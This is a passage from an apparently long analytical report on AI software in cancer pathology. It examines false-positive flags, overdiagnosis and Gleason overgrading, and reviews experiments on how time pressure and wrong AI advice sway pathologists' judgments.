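Suppose the AI raises 35 false flags and pathologists skip one check in five. If checking catches 90% of false flags, skipping nearly triples the number of false diagnoses, from 3.5 to 9.8. If checking catches only half, as might happen when most of the false flags are mimics such as adenosis, the number rises from 17.5 to 21. More time for checking would help a great deal in a laboratory where checks usually catch false flags, but one where they often miss them would gain more from training or extra stains.

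Specificity makes a similar difference. At 85.4%, the lowest specificity on the Iraqi slides, the software would raise 102 false flags, and about 29 would become diagnoses at *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.9. At Paige's 99.3%, it would raise about five, and one or two would become diagnoses.

Nobody has a reliable value for *s*, and the Delphi experts said only "often". The formula assumes that pathologists skip true and false flags equally often, which may be too pessimistic, since a flag on an obvious fold can look odd even at a glance. It also leaves out the false positives that pathologists make without AI. In Saraf and colleagues' study, the majority view of 11 unaided pathologists was wrong on two of the 41 benign slides, compared with three for the software. If a pathologist reconsiders a mistaken suspicion because the software didn't flag a benign slide, that offsets some of the harm.

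The rarer cancer is among the slides, the larger the share of the software's flags that are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 slides contained cancer, the software would flag 98 cancers and 45 benign slides, so almost a third of its flags would be wrong. In Saraf and colleagues' study, nearly three-quarters of the slides were malignant, and only three of the 112 flags were wrong. A pathologist who learned to trust the software on slides like those would trust it too much in a laboratory where most slides are benign.

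### Several slides for each patient

A prostate biopsy usually fills several slides, and one false flag is enough for a false diagnosis. At 95% specificity, the chance of at least one false flag among ten benign slides is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), if the errors are independent.

Slides from one man share the same staining, scanner and anatomy, so the errors are not independent. False flags will cluster, with several for some men and none for most. If they clustered completely, only 5% of men without cancer would have a false flag, so the real figure should lie between 5% and 40%.

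When a patient has many slides, a cancer that the software misses on one may well turn up on another, as Blilie and colleagues note. But each additional slide also gives the software another chance to flag cancer in a man who has none.

Careful checking probably catches more than 90% of false flags. If pathologists checked every flag and caught only 90% of the false ones, they would still report cancer on 0.5% of benign slides. With ten independent slides per man, about one cancer-free man in 20 would receive a false diagnosis, which seems far too many, although clustering would explain some of the excess. Skipping checks adds more false diagnoses when pathologists are better at checking. If they catch 99% of false flags, checking every flag leaves 0.35 false diagnoses per 1,000 slides, while skipping one check in five leaves 7.3.

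### Cancers that a check would confirm

None of this applies to overdiagnosis in the strict sense. Saraf and colleagues' software flagged two small areas of pattern 3 cancer that most of the 11 unaided pathologists had missed. The two reference specialists had also found them, so the study treated the tumours as real and counted both as correct detections by the software. It is unknown whether either man would ever have had symptoms.

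A pathologist would have reported cancer whether they checked those two flags carefully or accepted them unchecked. Ibex's second reader is meant to find such tumours, which CAP Today calls "small and rare missed prostatic cancers". Finding them can be useful because a tiny focus may be the edge of a larger or more aggressive tumour that the needle only grazed. But some men with such tumours would have been better off if nobody had found them.

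Standard accuracy tests cannot detect overdiagnosis, because they count every confirmed cancer as a success. *Lost in digitization*, a systematic review of digital pathology, found that none of its 12 studies explicitly reported the degree of overdiagnosis.

### The missing gold standard

In December 2019, dermatologist Adewole Adamson and overdiagnosis researcher Gilbert Welch argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that AI could make this problem worse. They restated the argument a month later in the *Miami Herald*, in "Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment."

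The argument starts with how the software learns, which is from images that pathologists have labelled "cancer" or "not cancer". Doctors and patients want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death, but a pathologist sees only a still image of it. Pathologists also disagree about small, early tumours far more than about large ones. Software trained on their labels can become more consistent than they are without being any better at telling which tumours will cause harm. Health Imaging also reports the argument that quick, cheap slide reading may encourage doctors to take more biopsies, which would create more chances of overdiagnosis.

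Adamson and Welch proposed that a diverse panel of pathologists label each training biopsy, and that the software learn three categories: all agree on cancer, all agree on no cancer, and disagreement. A result of disagreement would prompt the pathologist to look more closely and could give the patient and doctor a reason to consider less aggressive treatment. They did not expect this to settle what cancer is. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint* quotes their conclusion that machine learning "cannot solve the gold-standard problem, but it could further expose it".

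Later research supports the claim that pathologists disagree, most clearly for melanoma. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, published in 2025, eight expert pathologists agreed completely on only 424 of 792 suspicious skin lesions, and they disagreed especially often about early melanomas. The boundary between moles and melanomas also moves over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists reread old slides without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that their predecessors had called moles 20 years earlier.

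Blilie and colleagues' study shows how uncertain labels can lead prostate software to flag too much. Two pathologists reviewed the 22 slides on which the model, at the 0.50 cutoff, had missed a cancer. Three contained high-grade tumours, which were serious misses. But the reviewers agreed that most of the 22 did not meet the criteria for a definite cancer diagnosis, even with the available stains. The study still counted all 22 as missed cancers. To reach 100% sensitivity, the model had to flag these doubtful lesions too, along with many more benign slides.

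The prediction about more tissue is harder to assess. Urologists choose whom to biopsy mainly from blood tests and scans, and the price of reading a slide may have little influence on them. Still, Saraf and colleagues suggest that AI could help pathologists examine more tissue, including deeper sections that they don't routinely examine. They present this as a benefit, and it may be one, but Adamson and Welch describe how examining more tissue can lead to overdiagnosis.

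*Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions*, a 2021 melanoma paper, suggests other ways to build a better standard: consensus meetings, expert second opinions, clinical photographs, extra stains and molecular tests. It also cautions that oversimplified categories could prevent algorithms from revealing anything new about the disease. The suggested methods would probably reduce disagreement, but a panel using them could still agree to diagnose a cancer that would never have caused harm.

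The three-category scheme has the same weakness, which is serious for prostate cancer. A tiny but typical GG1 tumour would go into the "all agree on cancer" category, even though pathologists who agree on the diagnosis may not know whether the tumour will ever harm the patient. Health Imaging notes that Adamson and Welch acknowledged that three categories might be too few for Gleason scoring.

Training software on what happened to patients could help it tell harmless cancers from dangerous ones. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare*, from 2023, recommends tools that predict the risk of particular subtypes of cancer, because tools that lump harmless and dangerous disease together are likely to maintain overdiagnosis or make it worse. Egevad and colleagues describe a prostate model trained and tested on 16,204 biopsy slides from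 randomised trials, with ten-year outcomes. The model predicted outcomes 9% to 15% better than a standard set of risk groups. Outcomes are an imperfect standard, though, because once surgeons have removed a man's prostate, nobody can find out what his tumour would have done.

### How one grade changes treatment

Overgrading can harm a patient even if the diagnosis of cancer is correct. Zhu and colleagues explain that many AI studies separate GG1 from GG2–5 because the division represents whether a patient suits active surveillance or surgery. Under active surveillance, doctors monitor the cancer with regular tests and repeat biopsies, and treat it only if it seems to be progressing. The division is not absolute, because doctors also weigh the patient's age, blood tests and scans, and some men with GG2 tumours choose surveillance.

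The grading rule makes GG1 tumours especially easy for software to overgrade. Even a trace of a higher pattern counts, so a tumour that is 98% pattern 3 and 2% pattern 4 belongs in GG2, and mislabelling a few glands is enough to move a GG1 tumour there. To move a tumour from GG2 to GG3, the software must label more of it pattern 4 than pattern 3, which usually takes a larger error. Saraf and colleagues' software graded two of their four GG1 tumours as GG2 and the other two as GG3. Four slides are weak evidence, but Ji and colleagues found the same tendency in a much larger sample, where GleasonAI usually gave GG1 cores either the correct grade or the next one up.

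A man whose GG1 tumour is wrongly graded GG2 may have little to gain from treatment. Among 965 men in the Swedish study, those whom the software placed in GG2 died of prostate cancer at 1.27 times the rate of those it placed in GG1 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.80), so there may have been no difference. This is weak evidence about true GG2 tumours because some of the tumours the software graded GG2 were probably GG1. Doctors had also treated the men according to their original grades, which could have narrowed the gap.

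Removing the prostate can leave a man incontinent or impotent, and radiotherapy can also injure the bladder and bowel. A man with a harmless tumour, or no tumour at all, takes these risks without any benefit. Surveillance is much gentler, but it still involves years of tests, further biopsies and living with a cancer diagnosis. The harm from a false-positive diagnosis therefore depends partly on the grade assigned. A false GG1 would probably lead to surveillance, whereas a false GG5, which Saraf and colleagues' software assigned to two benign slides, could lead to immediate and intensive treatment.

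### Later steps that may catch the error

When pathologists are unsure whether a gland is cancerous, they usually use immunohistochemistry (IHC), most often to stain for the basal-cell proteins p63 and high-molecular-weight cytokeratin. If a group of glands lacks these proteins, cancer is likely. In the three laboratories that Blilie and colleagues studied, pathologists ordered these stains for 38% to 58% of patients, and 40% to 59% of the stained slides were benign.

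However, pathologists generally order the stain because they are in doubt, and a pathologist who accepts an AI flag without looking at the tissue has no such reason to order it. Some laboratories stain every prostate biopsy in advance, but this helps only if the pathologist looks at the stained slide.

Basal-cell staining can also mislead. Blilie and colleagues note that adenosis and atrophy, two of the conditions that look most like cancer, occasionally lack this staining in places. If the AI wrongly flagged one of them as cancer, the patchy stain could appear to confirm the diagnosis. The stain also does not show whether a tumour is pattern 3 or pattern 4, and in a tiny GG1 tumour it would support the diagnosis.

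A second pathologist has a better chance of correcting the grade. Saraf and colleagues cite a central review of 96 prostate biopsies in which the reviewers agreed completely with the original report in 72% of cases and lowered the grade in three-quarters of the others, or about 20 biopsies. Evans and Snead cite a review of 116 studies, covering many kinds of specimen, in which second readers disagreed with the first report in a median of 18.3% of cases and made a major change in 5.9%. Second opinions are less decisive in hard cases. Ji and colleagues compared three specialists on cancers that two of them had already graded differently, and each specialist's average agreement with the others was only 0.57 to 0.67 (kappa). A laboratory must also decide to ask for a second opinion, and a clear-cut AI result gives it less reason to do so.

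The last chance to catch a wrong diagnosis before treatment is often a case conference, where urologists and cancer specialists consider the pathology report alongside scans and other clinical information. Evans and Snead cite a study in which 5% of non-gynaecological specimens had near-miss errors, meaning that the clinician either stepped in before the patient was harmed or did not act on the wrong diagnosis. Doctors at a conference would probably question a GG5 report for a man with a normal scan and only slightly raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA), the blood marker that often prompts a biopsy. They would have little reason to question a small GG1 tumour in the same man. If that diagnosis were false, he would probably go on to surveillance, and even a clear biopsy a year later might not expose the mistake, because needles often miss small tumours.

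## Experiments on time pressure

The Delphi experts expected hurried pathologists to accept AI results without checking them, but they had no experimental evidence for this. Rosbach and colleagues have since run an experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* gives their fullest account of it. They gave pathologists ten seconds to judge an image and measured how much the AI's answer changed theirs. Under time pressure, the pathologists relied on the AI slightly more, but they didn't switch from correct judgments to wrong ones more often.

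### Ten seconds for an image

The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells, a figure needed for genetic tests. Pathologists routinely do this by eye, because counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ widely. Twenty-eight people completed the experiment: 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one member of staff who was not a doctor. All were volunteers from the researchers' professional network, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience.

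Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, after a two-week washout period, with AI. In the second round, the screen showed the AI's estimate, the cell it had most confidently classed as tumour and the one it had most confidently classed as non-tumour. Participants could also switch on coloured dots marking the cells the AI had detected.

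The participants saw real AI mistakes. The researchers had trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images, but most of the study images came from two other collections, one of which contained bowel cancer images. The model was highly accurate on about half the study images and made substantial errors on the rest. A commercial product would probably make fewer errors, so these participants had more to catch than most users would, and perhaps more reason to be wary.

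Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Ten seconds was the average time per image of the fastest person in a pilot test, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment. The image blurred after seven and a half seconds. Participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended, so the limit was less strict than it looked.

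### Counting harmful changes of mind

A negative consultation is a change from a right judgment to a wrong one, but an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells is rarely exactly right. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, which came from cell-by-cell annotations. They chose 25% because direct DNA sequencing requires that share of tumour cells. If a pathologist puts a sample above 25% when it is below, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

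The measure of negative consultations includes small changes near the 25% threshold but misses large ones far from it. Suppose the true value is 30%, and a pathologist first estimates 28%, then settles on 24% after seeing an AI estimate of 15%. That counts as a negative consultation, although the estimate moved by only four points. If the true value is 80% and the pathologist goes from 78% to 45% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%, the final error is 35 points, but the consultation doesn't count as negative because every number is above 25%.

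The participants made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of them, they changed their original estimate and crossed the 25% threshold to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a wrong estimate, and 38 were negative consultations, in which a correct estimate became wrong. Negative consultations made up about 7% of all the assisted estimates. On this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points without AI to 12.0 with it, a statistically significant improvement. Both results are possible because an estimate can move much closer to the truth without crossing the threshold.

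The chance that wrong advice will mislead a pathologist must be higher than 7%, because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start, and neither kind could become a negative consultation. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for four of the 20 images, and so gave wrong advice in 112 of the 560 estimates. If the participants had first been right in 90 of those cases, the 38 negative consultations would mean that the AI misled them in 42% of the 90. Rosbach and colleagues point out that 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% in an earlier review of other medical fields. The agreement is weak support, because any such rate depends on how often the system is wrong.

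Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 28% one day might well estimate 22% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. The participants' published data could provide a rough answer. When a participant went from a correct estimate to a wrong one even though the AI was right, the AI can't have been the cause, so the number of such cases would indicate how common ordinary variation was. Practice may also account for part of the improvement in accuracy, because everyone used the AI in the second round.

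### How far the estimates moved

Anchoring can occur without anyone crossing a threshold. Researchers often measure it with the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the pathologist kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's. The value is negative if they moved away from the AI's estimate and more than 1 if they went past it.

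To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a version based on absolute distances:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The average was 0.51. In earlier research, people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, and the paper concludes from this comparison that the AI had a moderate anchoring effect.

The second formula probably exaggerates reliance, because it counts movement in any direction as a response to the AI. Suppose the same pathologist first estimates 40% and ignores the AI's advice of 60%, but their second estimate differs from their first by ten points purely by chance. If it is 50%, their reliance is 0.5. If it is 30%, they have moved away from the AI's advice, but their reliance is still 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. A pathologist who ignores the AI would average 0.375, and would score 0 only by repeating their first estimate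 exactly.

A regression avoids some of this problem. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the participant's first estimate and the AI's number, plus a constant that could differ between participants. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's number 0.44. For the same first estimate, an AI number ten points higher would therefore raise the predicted final estimate by 4.4 points.

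Random changes in both directions tend to cancel out in this model, but it too can overstate the AI's influence. The AI's estimate and the pathologist's second estimate are both related to the true percentage, so they would tend to agree somewhat even if the pathologist never saw the AI's answer.

In the 234 estimates where the AI was further from the truth than the participant's first estimate, participants still gave its advice a weight of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), compared with 0.74 when the AI was closer. They seem to have recognised poor advice some of the time without being able to disregard it. But part of the gap between the two weights would appear even if they could not recognise poor advice, because the AI is most likely to be more accurate than a first estimate that was unusually bad, and a second attempt would usually be better even without advice.

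### What the countdown changed

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight of the AI in the regression | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight of the first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |

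The number of negative consultations was the same with and without the countdown. This is the most direct test of the warning about hurry, and it neither supports the warning nor rules it out. With 280 estimates in each condition, the true difference could be about four percentage points in either direction, so the countdown might have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it.

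Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made the harmful reversals more severe, since the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They report this difference descriptively, without a statistical test. Each average is based on 19 cases, and the errors vary widely (standard deviations of 20.7 and 17.4). If the cases are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference of 8.4 points runs from −4 to 21. Time pressure may well have made the errors larger, but these 38 cases can't establish it.

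The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 has stronger statistical support (p = 0.017). Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave figures of 0.49 and 0.55 in an earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The figures probably differ because the later analysis left out a few estimates for which the formula is undefined. The earlier report also gives reliance in the negative consultations as 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

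It is less certain whether the rise reflects more trust in the AI. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which would raise the reliance measure even if trust stayed the same. In the example above, if the second estimate varied by 15 points instead of ten, the average reliance of someone who ignored the AI would rise from 0.375 to about 0.53. The regression also shows a rise, and this problem affects it less. If both are right, the effect is real but small. When the AI's number is ten points higher, the final estimate rises by 4.1 points without the countdown and by 4.8 with it.

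The countdown also seems to have been a mild form of pressure. It had no significant effect on accuracy when all the estimates were analysed together (p = 0.19). Only a separate test of the unaided estimates showed a decline, which was barely significant even though the test was one-sided. Participants' average confidence with AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

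A heavy caseload works differently from a countdown, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. A pathologist with 15 cases left at five o'clock can decide which to hurry and which flags to leave unchecked. The experiment removed that choice by showing each image for ten seconds and then blurring it. The shortcut the Delphi experts described is a decision not to look at tissue that is still available. The researchers recorded the participants' estimates, not what they examined.

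When pathologists are unsure of a percentage, it may be reasonable for them to move partway towards the AI's number. They can't compromise like this on whether tissue is cancerous, and a glance at the glands will often settle that question. They might therefore resist a false cancer flag more easily than a wrong percentage, provided they look. The 7% doesn't estimate how often pathologists would report cancer that isn't there, so it can't replace the unknown *s* in the calculation of false-positive diagnoses.

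### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and found that reliance fell by 0.06 with each band (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). The model predicts a difference of 0.18 between the least and the most experienced, three times the effect of the countdown. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the study provides little evidence about trainees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment without a time limit in which experience reduced the influence of wrong advice but did not remove it.

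Relying less on the AI helps only when its advice is poor. A senior pathologist who discounts all of its advice will adopt fewer of its errors, but will also miss some chances to correct their own.

Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate was associated with slightly less reliance on the AI two weeks later (0.03, p = 0.050), while each extra point of confidence in the assisted estimate was associated with more reliance (0.08, p < 0.001). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI may follow it more closely. But participants rated their confidence after submitting the estimate, so adopting the AI's number could just as easily have made them more confident.

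Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, avoided this ambiguity by asking participants how confident they were before showing them the machine's answer. The participants, 129 members of the public, decided whether two photographs showed the same person. When the system was wrong, they switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one on 33% of trials where they had been guessing, 15% where they had been fairly sure and 7% where they had been certain. These percentages also count trials on which the first answer was already wrong, so participants abandoned right answers somewhat more often than the figures suggest. If pathologists behave similarly, the software's false flags will sway them most on doubtful glands, where they are least sure of their own judgment and the software is also often wrong.

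Average confidence among the pathologists rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it. Their accuracy also improved, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Extra confidence is a problem when the AI's output makes a pathologist more sure of a wrong diagnosis.

### When the pathologist and the AI are both wrong

Negative consultations start from a correct judgment, so they exclude cases where the pathologist is already wrong and the AI makes the same mistake. The pathologist then has what looks like a second opinion in favour of the wrong answer, and less reason to order a stain or ask a colleague. The companion paper by Rosbach and colleagues is about this problem, which they call false confirmation. They cite a study of doctors assessing the risk of repeated ear infections, in which almost none changed a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed. Those cases made up two-thirds of all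 errors in the study.

For the pathology experiment, the researchers examined 216 AI-assisted estimates that were more than five points off and in which the participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. For every extra ten points between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 6.1 points further from the AI's. The researchers interpret this as a sign that participants accepted wrong advice more readily when it was close to their own wrong answer.

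A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that pathologists always move 39% of the way towards the AI, whether or not it agrees with them. The researchers recognise this, and ran a second analysis to test whether participants gave more weight to advice that was close to their own view. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of a wrong first estimate, and 0.43 when it was further away. But the first figure comes from only 78 estimates and has a standard error of 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

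Participants were more confident when the AI's wrong answer was close to their own (average confidence 3.87) than when the AI had disagreed with them (3.24). Images on which people and software agree may simply look easier, which would also raise confidence. The result still matters for overdiagnosis, because a pathologist who mistakes adenosis for cancer and then sees that the AI has flagged it may feel sure enough not to order a stain. A rule that everyone must look at the tissue would not prevent this error, since the pathologist has already looked.

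The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen false confirmation, but the effect was 6.5 points without the countdown and 5.6 with it, which combine to give the overall figure of 6.1. They interpret this as a weakening of the bias, and suggest that hurried participants followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them. The two figures would also result if participants moved 35% of the way towards the AI without the countdown and 44% with it. This difference is largely the same rise in reliance, measured on some of the same estimates, so it is not a separate finding about time pressure.

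### A time limit on cancer diagnosis

An older Chinese experiment comes closer to a real caseload. In *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, Song, Zou and colleagues (2020) had 12 trainee pathologists classify 100 stomach slides as malignant or benign. In the morning they had one hour, or 36 seconds per slide, and in the afternoon they had no time limit. One group used microscopes, another used digital slides, and a third used digital slides with an AI heatmap and a cancer probability. The researchers chose the one-hour limit after a colleague and another trainee, reading the slides as fast as they could, took 40 and 52 minutes.

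Because the limit applied to the whole set, the trainees could hurry through the easy slides and save time for the difficult ones, as they would at work. Under the time limit, those who read digital slides without AI missed more cancers (sensitivity was 16 percentage points lower) and called more benign slides malignant (specificity was five points lower). The AI group's results varied less between the two sessions, and its average accuracy was one to six points higher than the other groups'.

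These results suggest that AI can help hurried pathologists avoid some mistakes, which counts against the idea that hurry and AI together must increase overdiagnosis. But the experiment was small. The trainees changed groups between sessions, so each comparison of hurried and unhurried reading involves different people, and they saw the slides again after only three hours. Song and colleagues also did not report how often the trainees accepted the software's false flags. The software would have produced some, since it flagged roughly one in five benign slides in a trial at the same hospital.

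### Hurry in other tasks

Psychologists have studied time pressure and automated advice for longer than pathologists have, mostly with volunteers and simple tasks. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, came closest to measuring skipped checks. Their participants searched for letters hidden in a simulated medical image, and mouse movements showed how much they searched. People searched less when they were short of time, and also when they had a highly reliable aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that the participants followed the aid without thoroughly checking it. Time pressure made people worse at finding the letters when they worked without the aid, but not when they had it, because the aid was usually right.

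The participants still did worse than the aid alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers. Hua and colleagues found the same in a face-matching experiment, where the system was right 92% of the time. Participants were right 65% of the time before they saw its answers and 79% of the time afterwards.

Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants changed their answer after seeing the system's in 17.7% of trials with the shortest time and 14.8% of those with the longest. Part of this difference arose because hurried first answers were more often wrong and so conflicted with the system's more often. The researchers had also predicted that hurried participants would accept more of the system's errors, but they found no significant increase. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced accuracy by 44% in the shortest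 condition and 31% in the longest. This difference was in the predicted direction, but the system made only two errors in each condition. As in the pathology experiment, reliance rose with time pressure, but the harm from wrong advice did not measurably increase.

The effect of time pressure may depend on whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to solve logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering followed its wrong advice more than those who answered first. The researchers did not find this difference without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues showed their pathologists the AI's number at the same time as the image, which is closer to showing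 the advice first. Although the pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, they may not have remembered them.

In another experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the time pressure on and off. Once participants had worked under pressure, they behaved much the same after it ended. If hurried habits persist like this, experiments that test the same people with and without a countdown will underestimate its effect, because some people will still be hurrying when there is no countdown. A pathologist who spends half the day on urgent cases might likewise read the remaining cases differently.

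Time pressure does not always increase reliance on automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied less on automated aids when time was short, and another in which time pressure did not change how strongly shoppers anchored on a price. Swaroop and colleagues describe research in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Time pressure increased or reduced their reliance on it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. One plausible reason for the reductions is that weighing advice also takes time, so a hurried person who already has an answer may save effort by ignoring the AI.

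The quality of the aid also matters, because following it helps only if it is better at the task than the person using it. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes an experiment in which time pressure made people worse at detecting threats in X-ray images, and a moderately reliable aid did not make up for it. Earlier researchers had reported that hurried people did better with an aid because they followed it, but this experiment did not reproduce that benefit.

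Clearer explanations do not seem to make up for a lack of time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. More information about the automation's reasoning improved their judgments but did not offset the effect of the shorter time.

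## Experiments in which the AI gave wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues measured their 7% rate of harmful changes on estimates of percentages. Other researchers had pathologists diagnose whole slides with and without AI, then looked at the slides the software got wrong. Wrong advice misled some readers in most of these studies. It seldom led pathologists to report cancer in benign tissue, but several studies made that less likely by letting them order more tests or asking for their own diagnosis first.

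### Carcinoma of the larynx

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, gave 115 throat biopsies, mainly from the larynx, to eight pathologists from different French hospitals. Each pathologist read all the biopsies once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. They chose between normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia and invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is a precancerous change. No antibody stain separates these four diagnoses, so pathologists must rely on the shape and arrangement of the cells. The software showed a diagnosis, a confidence score and an optional heatmap.

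The AI helped overall. Thirty-nine slides contained carcinoma, so each round included 312 readings of these slides. The pathologists missed the carcinoma in about 54 of these readings without AI and in 35 with it.

The software missed six of the 39 carcinomas, so the pathologists had wrong advice in 48 of the 312 assisted readings. They found the carcinoma anyway in 29 of the 48 and missed it in 19. In five of those 19, the study's "negative consultations", the same pathologist had made the right diagnosis without AI. In the other 14 the pathologist missed the carcinoma both times, so the AI may only have confirmed a mistake. The six slides were also hard to read, with crushed tissue, badly angled cuts or, in one case, a carcinoma growing under a normal surface.

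Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced pathologists are more likely to follow wrong advice. Two head and neck specialists missed carcinomas with AI that they had found without it, but both reported high-grade dysplasia, one of them overruling the software's milder diagnosis. A newly qualified pathologist and a non-specialist accepted diagnoses of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, which could delay treatment much longer. The pattern is plausible, and *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology* (Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues, 2024) cites a breast study in which senior pathologists used AI more effectively than trainees. But the larynx study's evidence is only a handful of readings by four people. All six missed carcinomas had a low confidence score, which the less experienced pathologists seem to have ignored.

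The slides that the software wrongly labelled as carcinoma matter more for overdiagnosis. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report three, all high-grade dysplasias. The software labelled two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. This is reassuring, but three slides are very few. The paper's statistics also suggest that there were more, since the software's 92.1% specificity for carcinoma would mean six false labels among the 76 slides without carcinoma.

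The pathologists reported carcinoma where there was none in about 36 of 608 readings without AI and about 32 with it. If the software really made only three false carcinoma labels, and the pathologists corrected them all, then it prompted none of these errors. A study that counted only errors the AI suggested would have missed them.

The AI also raised the pathologists' average agreement with each other from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.74. Some of this increase came from better diagnoses, but pathologists who follow the same software will also share some of its mistakes. Syrnioti and colleagues raise this possibility for AI in pathology generally. Shared mistakes would weaken the second opinion as a safeguard, because a colleague who has seen the same wrong result may agree for that reason alone.

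### The wrong type of liver cancer

In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) measured how wrong AI advice affected the classification of liver cancer. Eleven pathologists at Stanford sorted 80 slides into hepatocellular carcinoma, which resembles liver cells, and cholangiocarcinoma, which resembles bile ducts. The distinction affects treatment because a liver transplant is an accepted option for hepatocellular carcinoma but often unsuitable for cholangiocarcinoma.

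The pathologists had to find an area of tumour themselves and upload an image of it. The software then gave a probability for each tumour type and a heatmap. Average accuracy was 89.8% without AI and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This small change was the net result of two large changes in opposite directions.

| Tumours | Accuracy without AI | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong |
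|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 92% | 98% | 65% |
| Grade 3, the least typical in appearance | 76% | 95% | 31% |

The fall from 76% to 31% exaggerates the harm because the 76% covers all the grade 3 tumours, while the 31% covers only those that the software got wrong, which were probably harder for people too. Kiani and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between readings in which the software was wrong and unaided readings of the same slides. Wrong advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter (odds ratio 0.253, 95% confidence interval 0.126 to 0.507). A pathologist who would have been right 75% of the time unaided would therefore be right about 43% of the time.

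The effect appeared at every level of experience, including among specialists in liver and bowel pathology. The pathologists had to examine the tissue to choose an area, so a failure to look at the slides can't explain it. But every slide contained cancer, so none of the errors was a false-positive diagnosis.

Pathologists may also be slow to adjust how much they rely on a tool to what they know about it. Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, asked 116 pathologists and students to grade 12 prostate biopsies online. Accuracy was 87% without AI and 92% with it. Telling participants how accurate the algorithm was and how it reached its decisions made no significant difference. Their reliance correlated with how useful they believed AI to be in general, but not clearly with their opinion of this tool.

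Meyer and colleagues infer that pathologists are willing to rely on AI regardless of its accuracy. The experiment does not establish this, because it did not compare a good algorithm with a poor one. The averages also combine results for right and wrong advice, so they cannot show how often participants copied a grade that was too high.

### False flags on prostate biopsies

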